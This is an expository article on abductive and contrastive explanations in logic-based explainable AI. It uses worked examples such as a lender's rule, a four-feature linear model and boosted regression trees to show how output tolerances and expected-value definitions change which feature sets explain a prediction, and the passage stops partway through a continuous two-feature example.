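# Abductive and contrastive explanations when similar model outputs count as unchanged

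## What are abductive and contrastive explanations of a prediction?

Abductive and contrastive explanations are two ways of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that guarantee the output as long as they keep their current values, whatever happens to the rest of the input. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change could alter the output. Both belong to logic-based explainability, a branch of explainable AI that took shape in 2018 and derives explanations from the model by exact reasoning. LIME, one of the more popular tools, instead fits a simple linear model to approximate the complex one, so its explanations are not guaranteed to be true of the original. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) treats this lack of a guarantee as the main argument for the logical approach.

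Under the original definitions, an output counts as unchanged only if it stays exactly the same, which suits a classifier with few classes. Later versions count an output as unchanged if it is close enough to the original, or replace a condition that must hold for every input with an average over inputs.

### Models, instances and slices

A model f takes as input a value for each feature in a set F. Each feature has a domain, which is the set of values it can take, such as yes and no, the four blood groups, or all real numbers. A classifier returns one of a fixed list of classes, and a regression model returns a number, such as a price. The instance v is the input whose prediction we want to explain, and f(v) is the model's output for it.

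For any set S of features, the slice of S contains every input that agrees with v on the features in S. The other features can take any values in their domains, so a slice can include implausible inputs, such as a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience. If S is empty, the slice is the whole input space, and if S contains all the features, the slice contains only v.

The exact definitions are then short:

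- S is a weak abductive explanation if f(x) = f(v) for every input x in the slice of S.
- S is a weak contrastive explanation if f(x) ≠ f(v) for at least one input x that differs from v only on features in S.

In an abductive explanation, the features in S are fixed and the others vary, while in a contrastive explanation the reverse is true. So S is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the set of remaining features is not a weak abductive explanation.

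In a weak explanation, the set of features need not be minimal. A weak abductive explanation still carries the full guarantee for every input in its slice, but it may include features it could do without. An abductive explanation is a weak abductive explanation that no longer qualifies if you remove any features, and a contrastive explanation is a weak contrastive explanation with the same property. This property is usually called subset-minimality. Logicians also use "weaker" in nearly the opposite way, for a condition that more inputs satisfy, and in that sense the shorter explanation is the weaker one.

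### A lender's rule, worked by hand

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a guarantor (feature 1), a steady job (feature 2) and savings (feature 3). It returns "approve" if the applicant has a guarantor, or both a job and savings. The instance is an applicant who has all three, so the output is "approve". There are eight sets of features to test.

| Set S | Approvals in the slice of S | Abductive explanation? | Contrastive explanation? |
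|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | no | no |
| guarantor | 4 of 4 | yes, and the smallest | no |
| job | 3 of 4 | no | no |
| savings | 3 of 4 | no | no |
| guarantor, job | 2 of 2 | weak, not minimal | yes |
| guarantor, savings | 2 of 2 | weak, not minimal | yes |
| job, savings | 2 of 2 | yes | no |
| all three | 1 of 1 | weak, not minimal | weak, not minimal |

In the row for job and savings, two inputs share those values with the applicant, one with a guarantor and one without. The rule approves both, so the set is a weak abductive explanation. If only savings are fixed, the slice includes an applicant with savings and nothing else, whom the rule rejects. If only the job is fixed, the slice includes an applicant with only a job, whom the rule also rejects. If neither is fixed, the slice is the whole input space, which contains three rejections. The set is therefore subset-minimal.

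It isn't the smallest, though, since the guarantor alone also guarantees approval. A set is subset-minimal if every feature in it is needed, and smallest if no other qualifying set has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but some subset-minimal explanations are not the smallest.

A subset-minimal explanation can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, show this with a family of classifiers that return 1 when the first n features all equal 1, or when the last p features all do. The all-ones input has exactly two abductive explanations, one with n features and one with p. The lender's rule is the case n = 1, p = 2. With n = 1 and p = 1,000, a method that looks only for subset-minimality could return the explanation with 1,000 features instead of the one with a single feature.

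Most methods accept that risk because smallest explanations take a lot of computation to find. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give a procedure for finding a subset-minimal explanation. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, using one check per feature. A solver, a program for logical or numerical constraints, checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the output. Finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many checks in the worst case. Even for decision trees, where each check is fast, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that finding a smallest explanation is much harder than finding a subset-minimal one, which a very simple algorithm does efficiently.

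Even the smallest explanation can be long. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by their votes on 16 issues. For one Republican, the output had 30 abductive explanations, and the two shortest each included nine of the 16 votes. Across all the classifier's possible decisions, the explanations ranged from nine to thirteen votes.

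### Why this output, and what would have to change

An abductive explanation of an output names a part of the input that is enough to produce that output, whatever the rest of the input is. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 pixels. For one zero, three white pixels out of 256 form an abductive explanation, because the network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a zero, whatever the other 253 look like. This is true of the network, but it may not be a satisfying reason for the output, since most images with those three white pixels look nothing like a digit.

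A contrastive explanation identifies what would have to change to get a different prediction, and answers "why not something else?". *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) recommends it when the person asking had expected a different classification. For example, suppose the lender rejects an applicant who has no guarantor, no job and no savings. The rejection has two contrastive explanations: the guarantor alone, and job and savings together. Gaining what either one lists would get the applicant approved. Its abductive explanations are guarantor and job, and guarantor and savings, because lacking both items in either pair is enough for rejection.

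*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) introduced the contrastive definition with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. For a user at work and a short item by a known author in a new thread, the tree predicts "reads". Length is one contrastive explanation, because the tree would predict "skips" if the item were long. The paper gives length and thread together as the only abductive explanation, which is a slip. The tree predicts "reads" for a short item by a known author whether the thread is new or old, so length and author together are a second abductive explanation. The slip is easy to make because the item's path through the tree tests only length and thread. A path shows one sufficient set of features, but there may be others.

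The definition of a contrastive explanation requires only that some change to the features in S alters the output, so many other changes to the same features may leave it the same. In Darwiche's example, a small decision tree classifies a patient, Lara, as having a disease. She has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation. Weight has three possible values and blood type four, so there are six ways of changing both, but only three of them alter the output. For example, the output changes if Lara is underweight with type O, but not if she is underweight with type AB. The lender's rule avoids this problem only because a yes/no feature has just one other value.

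The definition also leaves the new output unspecified. Darwiche imagines a classifier that offers an applicant a large loan, a small loan or nothing. An applicant with a small loan who follows a contrastive explanation might end up with nothing. To prevent this, he merges "small loan" and "nothing" into one class before computing the explanation, so that any change of class means a large loan.

### Origins and names

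The idea appeared twice within a few months. Shih and colleagues defined the prime implicant explanation, or PI-explanation, while working on classifiers built from Bayesian networks. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of values that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if removing any value would break that guarantee. A PI-explanation is a prime implicant of the classifier's decision that also matches the instance. The lender's rule has two prime implicants for approval, "guarantor" and "job and savings", but an applicant with a guarantor and no job matches only the first.

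Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached the same notion from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would explain it. They treat the model as the background theory, its output as the observation, and the instance's feature values as the available assumptions. An explanation is a set of assumptions that, together with the theory, entails the observation. The name "abductive explanation" comes from this framing, which covers any model that can be written as constraints for a suitable solver, including neural networks. The contrastive definition followed in 2020, along with a proof that the full set of explanations of either kind determines the full set of the other.

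Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason". *Why this and not that?* (2025) points out that writers differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal by definition. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) doesn't require minimality, so an instance is always a sufficient reason for itself. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) doesn't require it either, and separates "local" reasons, which concern one instance, from "global" ones, which must hold for every instance. The explanations defined above are all local.

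| Term | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | abductive explanation |
| sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | abductive explanation |
| sufficient reason | *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* | weak abductive explanation |
| minimal sufficient reason | *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* | abductive explanation |
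| minimal sufficient reason | *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* | smallest abductive explanation |
| contrastive reason | *Unifying Formal Explanations* | weak contrastive explanation |
| necessary reason | Darwiche | contrastive explanation |
| necessary reason | Darwiche and Hirth | the abductive explanation, when there is only one |
| maximum contrastive explanation | Arenas and colleagues | the features left fixed by a smallest contrastive explanation |

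In the last row, the fewest changes correspond to the largest set because Arenas and colleagues list the features that stay fixed instead of those that change. "Counterfactual explanation" is sometimes a synonym for contrastive explanation, but *Hard to Explain* (2024) uses it only for the new values, not for the set of features that take them. The "minimum-cardinality explanation" of Shih and colleagues changes as many of the instance's yes-values to no as possible without changing the output, and leaves every existing no as it is. This differs from a smallest abductive explanation: for the Republican whose shortest abductive explanations needed nine votes, three yes-votes were enough for a minimum-cardinality explanation.

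### From classes to numbers

Nearly all of this work concerned classifiers. In 2024, Marques-Silva extended the definitions to regression models by replacing "the same class" with a yes/no test of whether two outputs count as the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same pair of definitions for classifiers and regression models.

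His example is a small regression tree. Features 1 and 2 take the values 0 or 1, feature 3 takes 0, 1 or 2, and the instance (1, 1, 2) has the output 1/2. Whenever feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1/2. When feature 1 equals 0, the output is 9/2 or 9/4 if feature 3 equals 1, and 0 otherwise. If only an output of exactly 1/2 counts as unchanged, feature 1 alone is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive explanation.

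The conditional probability of an event, given that the features in S keep their values from v, is the share of the slice's total probability that falls on inputs where the event occurs. The expected value of a numerical quantity over the slice is its average there, with each input weighted by its probability. Suppose all twelve inputs of the regression tree are equally likely and feature 2 keeps its value of 1. Six inputs remain, with outputs 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 9/4 and 0. The conditional probability that the output equals 1/2 is 1/2, and the expected output is 5/8. If a quantity can only be 0 or 1, its expected value equals the probability that it is 1, because the average of zeros and ones is the proportion of ones. For example, if the lender's rule returns 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and all applicants are equally likely, its expected output with only the job fixed is 3/4, which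 is also the probability of approval.

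## Why is an exactly unchanged output too strict, and what replaces it?

Under the exact definition, a set S is a weak abductive explanation only if f is constant on the slice of S. Classifiers often meet this condition because they have few classes and give many inputs the same class. A regression tree can meet it too, since all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same number. That is why a single feature was enough to explain the output 1/2 in Marques-Silva's tree.

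Linear models and neural networks that return a number rarely have such flat regions. Changing almost any feature moves the output a little, and exact equality disqualifies a set whether the output changes in the tenth decimal place or by a million dollars.

### A linear model with four features

As an example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄ has four features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output for the instance v = (1, 1, 1, 1) is 6.5. Switching a feature to 0 lowers the output by that feature's weight, and no other change can make up the loss because every feature is already at 1.

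If only an output of 6.5 counts as unchanged, we can't leave any feature free, so the only abductive explanation is the full set of four features. Its slice contains only v, so it guarantees only that the same input gets the same output. Each feature on its own is a contrastive explanation, since switching it alone changes the output.

These answers don't depend on the weights. They would be the same if feature 4 had a weight of 0.0001, or for any other model whose output changes whenever we change a single feature of v. For such a model, the exact definitions show only that every feature has some effect.

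If changes of up to 1.5 count as no change, features 3 and 4 can vary freely, because together they lower the output by at most 1.5. Features 1 and 2 can't, because each alone lowers it by more than 1.5. The only abductive explanation is now {1, 2}, and the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}, so both kinds of explanation leave out the features that matter only a little.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees* that a regression model's output only needs to stay within some interval, because nobody would mind if it were very slightly higher or lower. Classification is different because there is usually no meaningful distance between two classes.

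### A test for similar outputs

The similarity predicate σ is a yes/no test on an input x. It equals 1 if f(x) is similar to f(v), and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva defines it separately for the two kinds of model:

- For a classifier, σ(x) = 1 if f(x) = f(v).
- For a regression model, σ(x) = 1 if |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ is the largest change in output that still counts as no change. When δ = 0, the outputs must be exactly equal. The other definitions stay the same, except that σ(x) = 1 replaces f(x) = f(v) and σ(x) = 0 replaces f(x) ≠ f(v).

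The tolerance is older than this definition. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) used one to explain neural networks, setting it to 0 for classifiers and to a chosen allowable change for regression. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) credits *VeriX* for the idea and writes the same-class test as a difference of at most 0 between class numbers. This is harmless at 0, but a positive tolerance on class numbers would treat blood group 1 as closer to group 2 than to group 4.

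It is easy to misclassify an output that differs by exactly the tolerance. For his regression tree, Marques-Silva sets the tolerance δ to 1/2 and gets the same answer as with exact equality, feature 1 alone for both kinds of explanation. But the output at v is 1/2, so an output of 0 differs from it by exactly 1/2, which his definition counts as similar. The only dissimilar outputs are then 9/4 and 9/2, and the tree returns those only when feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1. Fixing either feature at its value in v rules them out, so feature 1 and feature 3 are each an abductive explanation, and the only contrastive explanation is the pair. His answer is correct for every tolerance below 1/2.

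*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) extends the tolerance to the inputs. The user specifies what counts as close for each feature as well as for the output, in absolute or relative terms. A "fixed" feature may then move a little, so the slice contains more inputs. This makes the abductive condition harder to meet, whereas a tolerance on the output makes it easier. Even the full set of features can fail the condition if some input close to v in every feature has a dissimilar output. With a tolerance on the output alone, the full set always meets the condition.

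### Intervals, minimum confidence and the reject zone

Audemard and colleagues count an output as similar if it lies in an interval I that contains f(v). The interval need not be centred on f(v). For example, a lender might not mind if a predicted loan rose by 500 dollars but care if it fell by 100 dollars. The tolerance δ is the special case in which I runs from f(v) − δ to f(v) + δ.

Other versions adapt the test to classifiers that compute a score before they choose a class. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) make the opposite complaint, that the same-class test is too loose. In their example, a model that classifies irises as setosa or another species gives one flower a 98% chance of being setosa and another 51%. The same explanation, petal length and petal width, covers both flowers, although the model is close to guessing on the second.

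They therefore require the model's confidence in the predicted class to stay at or above a chosen minimum throughout the slice, so a rise in confidence never counts as a change. Their models are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees and choose the class by the sign of the total. Setting the minimum at the boundary between the classes gives the ordinary same-class test, and any higher minimum gives a stricter one.

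The minimum can't be higher than the model's confidence for the instance itself, because v belongs to every slice. In one of their examples, petal width alone guarantees "setosa", with a confidence of either 99.3% or 95.3% depending on petal length. The flower being explained has a confidence of 95.3%, so no explanation of it can guarantee a higher confidence. In their experiments, explanations with a required minimum were only modestly longer than ordinary ones.

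*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) uses a similar test to explain why a model declines to answer. Its linear classifiers return one class if the score is above an upper threshold, the other if it is below a lower threshold, and no class if it is in between, in the reject zone. A set S explains an abstention if the score stays in the reject zone for every input in the slice of S.

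Suppose the four-feature model above abstained on scores between 4.5 and 7. It would abstain at v, where the score is 6.5, and {1, 2} would explain why. With those two features fixed, the score can't fall below 5 or rise above 6.5. If we also freed feature 2, the score could fall to 3 and the model would return a class. The explanation is the same as with a tolerance of 1.5, but here the limits come from the model's rule for abstaining instead of being chosen for the explanation.

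### The largest deviation

Whether a set passes any of these tests depends on how far the output can move within its slice. For the symmetric test, only one number is needed, the largest deviation:

d(S) = the maximum of |f(x) − f(v)| over all inputs x in the slice of S.

With real-valued features, the deviation may approach a limit without reaching it, in which case d(S) is that limit. Either way, S is a weak abductive explanation exactly when d(S) ≤ δ. It is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when d(F \ S), the deviation with all the other features fixed, is greater than δ.

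For the four-feature model, d(S) is the sum of the weights outside S, so d({1, 2}) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and d({1}) = 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. This sum is valid because the features don't interact and all the changes push the output in the same direction. In general, an increase from one feature can cancel a decrease from another, so the largest deviation has to be taken over all combinations of changes.

For an interval that isn't centred on f(v), we need the largest rise and the largest fall separately. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calculates both even for a symmetric tolerance, and requires each to be at most δ. Audemard and colleagues define the imprecision of an explanation as the distance between the highest and lowest outputs in the slice. This imprecision equals the largest rise plus the largest fall, so it lies between d(S) and twice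 d(S).

Adding a feature to S removes inputs from the slice, so d(S) never increases. The full set has a deviation of 0, so it always qualifies. The empty set's deviation, d(∅), is the largest the model can produce from f(v). If δ is at least that large, every output counts as similar and the empty set is an explanation.

The table shows what happens to the four-feature model as the tolerance rises. There are 16 sets of features in total.

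| Tolerance δ | Weak abductive sets | Weak contrastive sets | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 1.5 | 4 | 12 | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |
| 3.5 | 10 | 6 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| 4.5 | 12 | 4 | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} |
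| 6 | 15 | 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 6.5 | 16 | 0 | the empty set | none |

Raising the tolerance never disqualifies a weak abductive set or creates a new weak contrastive one. But the number of minimal abductive explanations can rise or fall. There is one at tolerance 0, two at 1 and one again at 1.5. The number can fall because a newly qualifying set makes any larger set that contains it redundant.

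A tolerance of 6 is about as uninformative as exact equality. At a tolerance of 0, changing any one feature changes the output, so all four must be fixed to keep it unchanged. At 6, fixing any one feature is enough for the output to count as unchanged, so all four must change before it counts as different. Explanations at both tolerances treat a feature with weight 3 the same as one with weight 0.5, so the useful tolerances are somewhere in between.

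### A loan of 2,000 dollars

Audemard and colleagues give the example of a small boosted regression tree that predicts how much a lender will grant an applicant. The applicant earns 2,200 dollars a month, is self-employed and married. Three trees contribute 1,500, 250 and 250 dollars, so the prediction is 2,000 dollars.

Their explanations consist of yes/no conditions taken from the trees, such as "income above 2,000 dollars", whereas the definitions above would fix income at exactly 2,200 dollars. One feature can appear in two conditions, such as a lower and an upper limit on income.

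Holding the prediction at exactly 2,000 dollars takes four conditions: income above 2,000, income no higher than 3,000, self-employed, and married. If anything from 1,750 to 2,250 dollars counts as similar, they give two explanations with three conditions each:

- income above 2,000 dollars, self-employed, and married
- income above 2,000 but no higher than 3,000 dollars, and self-employed

The explanation can omit either the upper limit on income or the marriage condition, but not both. If the interval is 1,500 to 2,500 dollars, the only explanation is that income is above 2,000 dollars. Raising the tolerance from 250 to 500 dollars removes employment and marriage from the explanation.

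The shorter explanation also gives a weaker guarantee, since an income above 2,000 dollars ensures only that the output is between 1,500 and 2,500 dollars. The model's outputs across all possible applicants range from −100 to 2,500 dollars, so with a tolerance of 2,100 dollars the empty set would explain the prediction.

An explanation can guarantee a narrower range of outputs than the interval allows. For example, every applicant who is married, self-employed and earns more than 2,000 dollars gets between 2,000 and 2,250 dollars. None gets less than the original prediction, although the interval allows a drop of 250 dollars. The actual range is therefore worth calculating after finding an explanation, and Audemard and colleagues give an algorithm for each step.

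They tested both on ten datasets, with 100 instances from each. They set the tolerance to a percentage of the model's estimated output range. These are some of the average explanation sizes for models trained with LightGBM, a common program for building boosted trees:

| Dataset | Conditions describing the instance | Conditions in the explanation, tolerance 0.5% | Conditions in the explanation, tolerance 2.5% |
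|---|---|---|---|
| red wine quality | 21.5 | 21.2 | 19.9 |
| aerofoil noise | 8.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| house prices | 61.8 | 49.5 | 33.9 |
| bike sharing, daily | 19.3 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| abalone | 17.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Tolerance shortens explanations a great deal for some models and very little for others. The bike-sharing explanations shrink from more than half of the conditions to about a fifth, while the wine explanations stay nearly as long as the description of the wine. For abalone, two conditions are enough even at a tolerance of 0.5%, and the outputs they allow span on average only about a tenth of the permitted interval, so a looser tolerance could hardly shorten the explanations. For house prices, the outputs allowed at 0.5% span nearly all of the permitted interval, and a looser tolerance removes many more conditions.

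### How large should the tolerance be?

The definition leaves the choice of δ to the user. Létoffé and colleagues point out that δ can't be arbitrarily large, and in their examples they pick a value small enough to separate the outputs they want to distinguish. That works for a model with four possible inputs, where anyone can see which differences matter, but it doesn't show how to choose δ for a real model.

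One way to choose a tolerance is to start from the model's existing error. Wu and colleagues explain a network that uses a camera image to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. On the six images they show, its estimates are off by 2 to 20 centimetres. A tolerance of one millimetre would count differences far smaller than these errors as changes. The red-wine model in the table accounts for only 42% of the variation in the quality scores it predicts. An explanation that needs 20 of 21 conditions to hold its output steady may be preserving more precision than the prediction has.

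Audemard and colleagues suggest using a prediction interval, a statistical estimate of the range in which the true value is likely to lie, to set the tolerance. The tolerance then depends on how uncertain each prediction is. The more uncertain the prediction, the wider the interval and the shorter the explanation tends to be. A reader might therefore take a very short explanation to mean that the case is simple, when it could instead mean that the prediction is very uncertain.

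The tolerance also has units. A tolerance of 250 is moderate for a loan in dollars and a hundred times stricter if the same model reports cents. Expressing it relative to something else avoids this, but each choice of yardstick has its own problem:

- A percentage of f(v) shrinks to nothing when the output is close to 0.
- A percentage of the output range requires knowing the range. Audemard and colleagues estimate it by adding up the lowest leaves of all the trees, and then the highest. No single input may be able to reach all those leaves, so the estimate can be too wide and the tolerance looser than it appears.
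- A multiple of the standard deviation of the target, which measures how much the true values typically vary, is the choice in *ComplAI* (2022). Its example is a house with a predicted price of 10,000 dollars, a standard deviation of 10 dollars and a multiple of 100, so only prices below 9,000 or above 11,000 dollars count as different. The arithmetic is right, but hardly any house in such a market would differ by a hundred standard deviations.

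When the output feeds into a decision, that decision is a better guide than any of these. Suppose the model predicts 2,000 dollars and the applicant needs 1,800 to buy a van. A prediction of 1,850 would still be enough, but 1,750 would not. The output should therefore count as unchanged if it stays at or above 1,800, which allows a fall of up to 200 dollars and any rise. *ComplAI* also supports this, with separate lower and upper tolerances and the option of counting changes in only one direction. In the reject zone example, the decision rule sets both limits.

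### Is the tolerance arbitrary?

Often no such decision is available, and then the choice of threshold looks arbitrary. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) raises this objection to using thresholds to find a counterfactual, the nearest input whose output differs by at least a set amount. Two thresholds can give counterfactuals that are far apart, and we have no way to know in advance which threshold to prefer. The paper calls such thresholds brittle and proposes a formulation without them.

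The four-feature model has the same weakness. Feature 4 is in the abductive explanation at a tolerance δ of 0, in none at 0.5, in one of two at 1 and in none at 1.5. So the conclusion that feature 4 "plays no part" in the prediction depends partly on the choice of δ.

Still, the choice of δ affects only which true explanation we report. Fixing features 1 and 2 keeps the output within 1.5 of the original, whatever tolerance we choose. Reporting d(S) along with S removes much of the problem, because the reader can see at which tolerances the explanation would still hold. And with a finite number of features, the explanations can change at only a finite number of tolerances. In the example, every tolerance from 1.5 up to but not including 2 gives the same explanations, so a user who can't decide between 1.6 and 1.9 can use either. A user who can't decide between 1.4 and 1.6 should look at the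 explanations for both.

Methods that don't use a tolerance still require a choice of reference value or class boundaries. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a regression model lacks the natural point of comparison that a classifier has, the threshold at which "cat" becomes "not a cat". The paper recommends that the user supply a reference value. Many methods instead divide the outputs into classes and explain the class, but Audemard and colleagues note that these cut-offs can be more or less arbitrary as well.

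Fixed cut-offs also cause problems near class boundaries. If one class ends at 2,010 dollars, a prediction of 2,000 counts as different from 2,011 but may count as the same as 1,500. An interval around f(v) always leaves room on both sides, but similarity then no longer sorts outputs into groups. With a tolerance of 250 dollars, 2,000 is similar to 2,200 and 2,200 is similar to 2,400, but 2,000 isn't similar to 2,400. Two applicants with similar predictions can therefore need different explanations even if they differ in only one feature.

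### Every input, however unlikely

The abductive condition is also strict because it must hold for *every* input in the slice, including inputs that never occur. A tolerance loosens the test for each input, but every input still has to pass. A single unrealistic input with a dissimilar output disqualifies a set, even if a billion realistic inputs pass.

Suppose feature 1 in the linear model records whether the applicant is an adult, and the lender deals only with adults. Switching it to 0 still lowers the output by 3, so at a tolerance of 1.5 every abductive explanation must include it. Raising the tolerance to 3 would admit {2, 3, 4}, which omits feature 1, but it would also admit {1, 4}, which allows features 2 and 3 to lower the output by 3 for ordinary applicants. If we instead exclude the impossible inputs and keep the tolerance at 1.5, feature 2 alone is the explanation, because with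 it fixed, only features 3 and 4 can still vary.

Marques-Silva acknowledges the criticism that many of the inputs are unrealistic and describes work that infers constraints on the inputs and ignores any input that violates them. The algorithms of Audemard and colleagues do this to a limited extent. They rule out contradictory combinations of conditions, such as an income above 2,000 dollars that isn't above 1,000, but they still include unlikely applicants.

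Wu and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor realistic to allow every possible input, so they limit how far the free features can move from their values in v. For the aircraft images they allow changes of 5%, which might represent a difference in brightness due to the weather. Their method has two settings, one for how much the input may change and one for how much the output may change, and either can be set badly. For one handwritten zero, limiting each pixel's change to 1% is so restrictive that the network's answer never changes, and the explanation is empty even though the output has no tolerance.

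Another option is to keep all the inputs but weight them by how likely they are, and accept a set if the output is similar with high enough probability. Unlike a tolerance alone, this permits some dissimilar outputs in the slice. A method can use either change or both. For example, it can require every output to be within 250 dollars, 95% of outputs to be exactly the same, or 95% of outputs to be within 250 dollars.

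## How are the two explanations defined by an expected value?

A definition can be written in terms of probability without allowing any dissimilar outputs. In December 2024, Létoffé and colleagues defined both kinds of explanation by the expected value of the similarity predicate σ. Write E[σ | S] for the expected value of σ given that the features in S keep their values from v. Because σ is always 0 or 1, this is the probability of similarity. The definitions are:

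- S is a weak abductive explanation if E[σ | S] = 1.
- S is a weak contrastive explanation if E[σ | F \ S] < 1.

The contrastive condition fixes every feature outside S, so only the features in S can change. As before, dropping the word "weak" means S is also subset-minimal.

An average of zeros and ones can't be more than 1, so "below 1" means the same as "not equal to 1". So S is still a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the remaining features are not a weak abductive explanation.

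### Four inputs and two tolerances

Létoffé and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a regression model that has only four possible inputs. It belongs to a family of models with a parameter α, here set to 1/4. Features 1 and 2 each take the value 0 or 1, and the outputs are:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output | Distance from f(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
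| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The instance v is (1, 1), so f(v) = 1. With a tolerance δ of 1/4, only the two inputs in which feature 1 equals 1 have similar outputs. With a tolerance of 1/2, the input (0, 1) also counts as similar, because its output differs from f(v) by exactly the tolerance. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected values are:

| Features fixed | Inputs in the slice | E[σ \| S], tolerance 1/4 | E[σ \| S], tolerance 1/2 |
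|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

To test whether a set is a weak abductive explanation, look at its own row. To test whether it is a weak contrastive explanation, look at the row for the other features. For example, {1} is a weak contrastive explanation at a tolerance of 1/4 because the value in the row for feature 2 is only 1/2. The full results are:

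| Tolerance | Weak abductive sets | Abductive explanations | Weak contrastive sets | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | {1}, {1, 2} | {1} | {1}, {1, 2} | {1} |
| 1/2 | {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

At the smaller tolerance, feature 1 alone is the explanation, and changing it is enough to make the output dissimilar. At the larger tolerance, fixing either feature keeps the output similar, so both have to change to make it dissimilar. The upper row applies to any tolerance below 1/2, and the lower row to any tolerance from 1/2 up to but not including 3/2.

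These are expected values of σ, which can differ a lot from expected values of f. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed and 5/4 with feature 2 fixed. Both are within 1/4 of f(v), although half the individual outputs in each slice are not. A test of whether the average output is similar would accept every set of features at a tolerance of 1/4, including the empty one. (SHAP scores, a popular measure of feature importance, use the average output.)

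### Why "equals 1" is not a relaxation

The average of a list of zeros and ones equals 1 only if the list contains no zeros. If 20 yes/no features are free and all inputs are equally likely, the slice has 1,048,576 inputs, and a single dissimilar output lowers the expected value to about 0.999999. The set then fails, just as it would if half the outputs were dissimilar.

The condition becomes looser only if we accept values below 1, down to some probability threshold τ. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), the threshold definition matches the exact one when the threshold is 1. The paper shows that a threshold of 0.999999 can permit far smaller sets, using a linear classifier whose smallest exact explanation has 251 features.

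Requiring an expected value of exactly 1 also makes the probabilities nearly irrelevant. In the four-input model, suppose v has a probability of 0.97 and each of the other inputs 0.01. At a tolerance of 1/4, the expected value rises from 1/2 to 0.98 with nothing fixed, and from 1/2 to about 0.99 with feature 2 fixed. Both sets of fixed features would now meet a threshold of 0.95. But neither value is 1, so the abductive and contrastive explanations don't change. They are the same for every distribution that gives each of the four inputs a positive probability.

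Probabilities of zero do affect the explanations. If the input (0, 1) never occurs, fixing feature 2 gives an expected value of 1 even at a tolerance of 1/4. The abductive explanations become {1} and {2}, and the only contrastive explanation becomes {1, 2}. Raising the tolerance to 1/2 gave the same explanations by counting more outputs as unchanged. Here they change because we no longer count an impossible input, as with the lender who deals only with adults.

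On a finite domain where every input has positive probability, the expected value is 1 exactly when the condition holds for every input. Marques-Silva gives both versions and recommends the probabilistic one when exact computation is impractical.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) claims that no earlier probabilistic framework covered continuous regression. The definitions of Létoffé and colleagues cover regression models with real-valued features and use expected values, but they require the expected value to be exactly 1. The claim is therefore compatible with these definitions if "probabilistic" means that some dissimilar outputs are allowed.

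### Two continuous features

Létoffé and colleagues also give a model whose two features can take any value from −1/2 to 3/2. The features are independent and uniformly distributed, which means that intervals of equal length are equally likely. The output is:

- x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2
- x₂ + 1 if x₁ is below 1/2 and x₂ is at least 1/2
- x₂ − 2 if both are below 1/2

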